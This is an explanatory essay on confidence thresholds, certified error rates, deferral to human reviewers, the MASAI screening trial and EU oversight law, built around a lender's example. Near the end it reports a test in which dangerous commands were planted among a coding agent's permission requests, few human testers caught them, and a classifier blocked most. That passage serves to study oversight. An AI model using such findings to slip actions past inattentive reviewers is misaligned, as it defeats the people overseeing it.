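To make a firm claim about selective error, the lender needs cases that it did not use to choose the threshold. Suppose it fixes the threshold in advance, and staff check 299 automated answers and find no errors. If the true selective error were 1%, the chance of a sample this clean would be

0.99^299 = 4.95%.

The lender can therefore claim with 95% confidence that selective error is at most 1%. If staff find errors, it needs a larger sample to make the same claim:

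| Errors found | Automated answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

These numbers come from the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact limit for a proportion, and count only automated answers. At 47% coverage, staff would need to label about 640 answers to get 299 above the threshold. The lender needs far more automated answers if the system's true error is just below the target. If selective error is really 0.8%, it needs over 5,000 for an even chance of proving that the error is below 1%.

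A lender that tries many thresholds on one sample and keeps the best may choose one that looks good only by luck. With 50 candidate thresholds, the simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false claim by 50, which raises the minimum error-free sample from 299 to 688. The lender can instead test the thresholds one at a time from the highest down and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because a false claim can occur only if the first threshold that is truly too low passes its test. Both procedures are forms of Learn-Then-Test, which *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as treating the choice of threshold as a multiple-testing problem.

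Shen applied such a certificate to 11 small language models that stated their own confidence, using 200 labelled questions for each of two benchmarks. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark got a threshold at a maximum error of 20%, and none did at 10%. A model can fail at 10% even if its error rate is lower. The largest Qwen model was wrong on only 8.2% of test questions from one benchmark, but a model with that error rate makes about 16 mistakes in 200 questions, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 12% even before any correction for trying several thresholds. The lender could fix this with more labels.

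### Conformal risk control and its limits

Some outputs are partly right. If the assistant copies ten figures from a payslip and gets one wrong, the lender may want to count that as a loss of 0.1 instead of a complete error. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, sets a threshold to control the average loss.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a version that again moves down from the highest threshold. At each step the software calculates

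average loss above the threshold + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of labelled cases above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance of a false claim. It continues while the sum is no more than the target. With 500 payslips, a δ of 0.10 and an average loss of 4%, the margin is 5.5 percentage points and the sum is 9.5%. That meets a target of 10% but not one of 5%.

Kotte also gives the smallest share of cases that any method must send to people when the average loss μ exceeds the target α:

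(μ − α) / (1 − α).

If the assistant is wrong 16% of the time and the target is 1%, the lender must review at least 15% of answers. That minimum is enough only if every wrong answer has a lower confidence score than every right one. Jev's scores fell far short of this when it checked exam answers. Under the formula, a selective error of 1.5% requires reviewing at least 9% of cases, but Jev's 0.90 threshold sent 53% to review.

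The guarantees from both methods assume that the labelled cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same population. The changes that undo calibration also break this assumption, as does labelling only complaints. When Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. A method that adjusts the threshold after each result also missed the target in 14 tests, though it worked much better when the data changed gradually. The steel model's accuracy fell from 99% to 88% with mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, and to below 40% with stronger ones.

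Even a valid certificate covers only the average error across all automated cases. Suppose 95% of these cases are in English, with a selective error of 0.4%, and 5% are in Welsh, with a selective error of 12%. The overall error is 0.98%, so the lender could truthfully claim an error below 1% even though about one in eight automated answers in Welsh was wrong.

### One threshold in 51 languages

Coverage can also differ between languages. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 requests for a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, to three typed decision interfaces. The models had to choose the user's intention from 59 options, such as setting an alarm. With a threshold of 0.9, coverage was:

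| Interface | English | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 59% | 36% | 27% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% |

English had the highest coverage on all three interfaces. For example, when a user asked for the time, Luna chose the right option in all three languages, but only the English request cleared the threshold, with a probability of 0.98 compared with 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

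The models were less accurate in most other languages, so some gap is what we would expect from calibrated scores. But Yao and colleagues also compared only requests that a model got right in both English and the other language. The English version still cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. The share of all requests that a model gets right but sends to a person anyway is

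accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error).

For Luna, 22% of users in English (78% − 59% × 0.949) and 32% in Swahili would have to wait for a person although the model had the right answer.

A lender that monitored only errors might not notice the gap, because selective error never exceeded 8.2% in any language. Luna's calibration error didn't reveal it either. Errors were much more common on another task, judging how two sentences relate, where 29% of Luna's automated answers in Urdu were wrong despite the 0.9 threshold.

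Translating the requests into English before classifying them reduced the average gap from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. Luna's coverage rose to 58% for Swahili and 57% for Javanese. The non-English requests were translations from English, so translating them back may have partly restored the originals, but the improvement remained when the researchers left out exact matches. Selective error also rose in some languages, including from 5.8% to 7.1% for Swahili on Luna. When the researchers instead set each language's threshold to aim for 5% selective error, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points after translation, down from 17.3 to 18.9.

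Separate thresholds need more labels than a lender might expect. A threshold that barely achieves 5% on a small sample will often miss that target on new cases, as about half did in this study. With 300 labels per language, the step-down test certified a threshold in 63% of attempts on Microsoft's interface and 55% on Perplexity's. On Luna, it certified one in only 18% of attempts, even with 500 labels.

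### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends cases to a person based only on how likely the model is to be right. It can therefore send a Javanese message to a reviewer who can't read Javanese, which doesn't help the customer. A method called learning to defer also estimates how likely it is that the reviewer would get the case right.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which decides whether to use the classifier or the expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

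average of [ (1 − r) × (1 if the model is wrong) + r × (1 if the expert is wrong) ],

where r is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 otherwise. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Training software can't minimise this quantity directly, because a count of mistakes doesn't change smoothly as the model's weights change. Mozannar and Sontag's main contribution is a smooth substitute that leads to the same best rule, given enough data.

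That rule leaves out the cost of the expert's time, which is £5 per review for the lender. Suppose the assistant has a confidence of 0.85 on two questions, one about hardship policy and one about foreign tax. An automatic answer to either question has an expected cost of £15. If a reviewer is right 99% of the time about hardship policy, a review has an expected cost of £5 + £1 = £6, so the lender should send that question for review. If the same reviewer is right only 80% of the time about foreign tax, a review has an expected cost of £5 + £20 = £25, so the automatic answer is better. A fixed threshold of 0.92 would send both questions to the reviewer.

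The lender needs examples of reviewers' decisions on all kinds of cases, along with the right answers, and this data is hard to get. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) tries to use as few examples as possible to find where a person makes mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) fits one model of accuracy to a whole team, with the reviewer's identity as an input, so it needs only one reviewer's decision per case. Reviewers also change as they gain experience or as policies change, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* addresses. If reviewers see only the cases that the system sends them, the lender learns nothing new about how they would do on the rest.

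A lender with a small team and few labelled decisions should probably start with a simple threshold. It could then add rules for obvious cases, such as sending Javanese messages only to staff who read Javanese.

### When there are too few reviewers

The cheapest threshold may send the team more cases than it can handle. In the example with Jev's figures, a threshold of 0.90 sends 530 of every 1,000 answers to review. If the lender gets 1,000 questions a day and its team can review only 200, the backlog grows by 330 cases a day.

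*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares Chow's cost model with models that fix the acceptable error or the coverage instead. If the lender can review only 200 answers a day, it would fix coverage at 80% and review the 200 with the lowest confidence, which means a threshold of about 0.70. With calibrated scores, Chow's model would give the same threshold if a review cost £30 instead of £8. The shortage of reviewers adds about £670 a day to the total cost in the earlier table, which the lender can compare with the cost of finding more reviewers.

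If some mistakes cost more than others, reviewers should see cases in order of expected loss rather than confidence. An answer about a £5,000 repayment with 0.90 confidence should come before an answer about a £10 card fee with 0.60 confidence, because the expected losses are £500 (10% of £5,000) and £4 (40% of £10).

The lender can also send doubtful cases to a more capable model before a person sees them. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, pass questions from a small model to a large one and then, if necessary, to an expert. They choose the thresholds to minimise

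P(wrong and not sent to a person) + λ_c × computing cost + λ_a × P(sent to a person),

where the two λs are the prices of computing and of human review. In most of their tests, this was more accurate than a single model and cost less.

The benefit of escalation depends on whether the second model can answer what the first one can't. When Liu and colleagues sent the roughly 10% of exam answers on which Jev was least confident to GPT-6.1, overall accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.7%. Sending the same number at random raised it only to 90.2%. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, the best second model added only 0.4 points.

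### Confident errors and random audits

Some wrong answers, like "three months" from the withdrawn 2024 policy, have high confidence, and no practical threshold will stop them. When Jev chose between two responses, a fifth of its mistakes had a confidence of 0.95 or more.

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether AI wrote a peer review. Its wrong predictions had an average confidence of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for its right ones, so a threshold is useful. With the threshold at 0.80, the system classified 79% of reviews automatically, with 94.7% accuracy. At that rate, it would classify 790 of every 1,000 reviews automatically and get about 42 of them wrong, and a wrong result could lead to a false accusation.

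The lender can't find confident errors by studying the cases that reviewers correct, since those all scored below the threshold. A system that learns from reviewers' corrections misses these errors too. Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade, for example, updates its thresholds using correct answers, but it gets those answers only for cases that it passes to an expert.

Staff have to check a random sample of automated cases to find errors made with high confidence. If a fault affects 1% of these cases, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 26%, so the lender should check a larger share of high-stakes cases. It then has to weight the results to keep those cases from distorting the overall error rate. For example, if staff check 10% of answers about repayments and 1% of the rest, each error found in the first group counts as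 10 and each error in the second as 100.

Audits also provide the labels the lender needs to recalibrate its scores and renew its certificates. At £5 a review, 300 checks a month cost £1,500. Audits work less well for the credit model's automatic refusals, because the lender doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Staff can check only whether the file was accurate.

### Agents that take many steps

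Suppose the lender replaces the assistant with an agent that handles a payment pause from start to finish. It finds the customer's account, reads the policy, checks documents, changes the payment schedule and writes a letter. If this takes 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^20 = 82%.

To get the whole task right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right 99.74% of the time. The success rate depends only partly on whether errors are independent. If every step is right 99% of the time, the share of tasks that succeed ranges from 80%, when no two errors occur in the same task, to 99%, when all the errors occur in the same tasks.

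More seriously, an early mistake can make later steps wrong without lowering their confidence. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account may then read the balance, calculate the new payments and write the letter without further error, with high confidence at every step. Even the lowest confidence among the 20 steps would then give no warning. An agent may also notice and correct an early mistake, so 82% is only a rough guide.

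Applying one cautious threshold to every step would cause frequent interruptions. If each step had an independent 5% chance of going to a person, 64% of tasks would stop at least once. The cost rule gives different thresholds for different steps. An error in a search that the agent can easily repeat might cost £10, which gives a threshold of 1 − 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47. An error in changing the payment schedule might cost £1,000, which gives 0.965. The cost of an early error has to include any damage it causes later, unless a later check would catch it.

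The lender could therefore require a person's approval just before the agent changes the schedule, however confident the agent is. That review can catch mistakes from all the earlier steps, but only if the reviewer sees which account and policy the agent used. Otherwise, the reviewer could approve a schedule that looks correct but is for the wrong customer.

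## How well people review the cases they are sent

Sending cases to a person reduces errors only if the person gets them right more often than the model would have. A lender can easily overestimate how often reviewers will be right, because they see the cases on which the model had low confidence, and the fraud-review study described earlier suggests that people tend to find those hard too.

### A good reviewer with a difficult queue

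Suppose again that the assistant's answers follow the pattern of Jev's answer checks and the lender uses a threshold of 0.70. Out of 1,000 answers, 817 go straight to customers and 183 go to a reviewer. This reviewer would get 95% right if they checked all 1,000, but only 75% of the 183. Both figures are possible if they would get nearly all of the other 817 right.

| | Errors in 817 automatic answers | Errors in 183 escalated answers | Total |
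|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 42 | 62 | 104 |
| Reviewer right 95% of the time | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| Reviewer right 75% of the time | 42 | 46 | 88 |

A lender that applied the 95% figure to the queue would expect review to halve its errors. The real reduction is 15%.

The assistant alone is right on 66% of the escalated answers. At the earlier costs of £5 a review and £100 an error, a review has to raise accuracy by five percentage points to pay for itself, so the reviewer must be right at least 71% of the time. A reviewer who accepted every escalated answer would leave the total at 104 errors and still cost £915. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would escalate about 350 more answers, of which the assistant gets 90% right, so a reviewer would have to get 95% of those right to justify the cost.

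The lender therefore needs to measure accuracy on escalated cases separately. A second person could decide a random sample of these cases without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's, and the lender could then carefully settle any disagreements. If the sample has 200 cases and accuracy is 75%, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

### Whether people and AI do better together

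*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

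| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| People were better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

One group of researchers used the same interface, and an AI with the same 73% accuracy, for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI did by itself. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

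The comparison is slightly unfair to combinations of people and AI. Even if people and AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any experiment, so picking the higher score afterwards inflates the baseline. This bias probably doesn't explain a gap as large as −0.54.

The age of these experiments is a more serious problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that they predate frontier language models and mostly tested classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

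Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. But it would take many such errors to reproduce the earlier pattern by accident.

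Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call the 2026 comparison exploratory because studies that offered explanations may have differed in other ways.

Most of these experiments tested something slightly different from escalation. In over 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. A lender with a threshold instead divides the work, so people see only the cases where the model is weakest. The 2026 analysis found that dividing the work correlates with better results, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the division caused them. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance.

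### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that a score can direct people's attention well comes from MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard procedure or to one in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

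The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
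| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the new procedure was at most 20% worse on interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by reporting the reduction as an established effect.

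The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening found 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Some were probably dangerous cancers that doctors caught early, and others might never have caused harm.

What the AI clearly did was save work. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, counted 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44.3%. The scores show why this was possible:

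| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Two radiologists read only 7% of the examinations, which contained 85% of the cancers found. The table alone can't prove that the scores were good, since radiologists may find more cancers where they look harder. But cancers missed among women with low scores would have appeared later as interval cancers, and interval cancers did not increase.

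The radiologists saw the risk score from the start, and Lång and colleagues intended it to influence them. The researchers expected fewer false alarms when radiologists knew cancer was unlikely, and fewer missed cancers when they knew it was likely. Because the false positive rate did not change, the researchers concluded that automation bias did no damage. That rate could show whether radiologists trusted high scores too much, but not whether they missed cancers by trusting low scores too much, so the later figures on interval cancers are better evidence.

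### How far the trial transfers

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, and the AI replaced only the second reader. The lender's threshold removes the only reader, so some loans are approved without human review. A lender that copied the trial would have one person review every loan file and a second person review the riskiest ones. The trial therefore doesn't support approving loans that nobody has read.

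In the trial, two readers also examined the scans most likely to show cancer, rather than those where the AI's confidence was lowest. For the lender, this would mean giving most attention to files with a high predicted risk, including those it now refuses automatically.

Reviewing a loan is a different kind of task from breast screening. Radiologists can look for a tumour in the image, and a biopsy soon confirms or refutes a suspicion, but a loan file doesn't show whether someone will default. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in perceptual tasks such as breast screening. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine at a single reading centre, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

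It also tested risk scores, triage and marks on suspicious areas together, so the contribution of each is unknown. Hiding the AI's result may also work. In ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, the AI acted as a third reader and the radiologists could not see its result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this also performed better than conventional reading.

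### Why reviewers miss errors

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

In a test with planted errors, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Only six testers caught a command that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

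Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with its classifier. The testers were not protecting their own code, and the comparison leaves out how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain except by fading attention.

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. The participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. Errors are less rare in the lender's queue, where 34% of the escalated answers are wrong at a threshold of 0.70, but the share drops to 14% at 0.95. A higher threshold makes the queue longer and gives reviewers less reason to stay alert.

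Time pressure makes this worse. If one reviewer has to check 183 answers in an eight-hour day, they have less than three minutes for each, which is probably not enough to find a second version of a policy. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, made the same point about overseers with tight schedules and many cases.

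Seeing the model's answer first also changes how people read a file, which is how the reviewer in the earlier example could miss the bank's letter about the missed payments. Agreeing with the model is quick and almost never has visible consequences for the reviewer. Loan outcomes become known late or never, so reviewers seldom learn of their mistakes.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One possible way to reduce overreliance on a model is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other designs that make people think before accepting advice. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, but the designs that reduced it most were also the ones people liked least.

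The remedy can also reduce accuracy. In a 2022 study of veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. For a lender, the remedy is therefore worthwhile only if its reviewers are better than the model on escalated cases.

When the reviewer decides independently of the model, the lender can compare the two decisions to see which cases need more time. Suppose a decision has two options, the model is right on 66% of escalated cases and the reviewer on 75%, and their errors are unrelated. The two will agree on 58% of cases and be right on 85% of those. When they disagree, the reviewer is right only 61% of the time, so these are the cases to send to a second reviewer. In practice, some cases are hard for both the model and the reviewer, so their agreement is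 less reliable than this calculation suggests.

The lender can also plant cases with known errors. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short retraining periods, with many targets and full feedback, helped people keep finding rare targets later. People improved because they became more willing to report a target, not because they got better at seeing one, so the retraining can also bring more false alarms. The lender should therefore plant correct cases too and count how many its reviewers wrongly reject. It must also keep planted decisions from reaching customers.

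Asking people to review fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. This is consistent with the case for requiring one careful approval before an agent changes a customer's payments, but it doesn't test whether that improves review, because plans may deserve more objections.

### When a person's involvement counts in law

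Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, an applicant it refuses automatically can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a person review it, however confident the model was.

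The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each refusal. A lender refused a loan to OQ, a German woman, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave OQ her score but didn't tell her how it had weighted her data, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

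The Court treated producing the score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, a phrase quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that otherwise the agency could call its score mere preparation, which would leave a gap in protection. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender.

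The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. European data protection regulators had already said in guidance that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If the lender's reviewers refused 99% of the files that the model scored above 24%, the lender would struggle to show that the reviewers were making the decisions. A record of how often reviewers depart from the score, and why, would be useful evidence.

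Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as the lender's credit model, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, and the Article sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch.

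These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law moved the start dates for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Whether oversight rules make poor systems acceptable

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the oversight that the policies expect. The policies also legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can point to a human overseer instead of showing that it should use the algorithm at all. Vendors and agencies can then escape responsibility for the harm. The lender could likewise blame the reviewer who missed the bank's letter, even though it gave that reviewer three minutes and a misleading score.

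Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

Green acknowledges some contrary evidence. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored reports of possible neglect. People can therefore catch mistakes in some settings, and requiring a reviewer may prevent harm even if nobody has measured the effect. Reviewers also do things that accuracy figures don't measure, such as reading a letter whose contents aren't in the data and giving the applicant someone to argue with.

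This reply is a good reason to keep reviewers, but not to assume that they work. MASAI came close to the standard of evidence Green asks for, since it compared people and software together with existing practice before wider use. Few lenders could run a trial that large, but within a few months a lender can find out how many planted errors its reviewers catch. If they catch one in seven, as the coding testers did, the lender should not present their approval as a safeguard.
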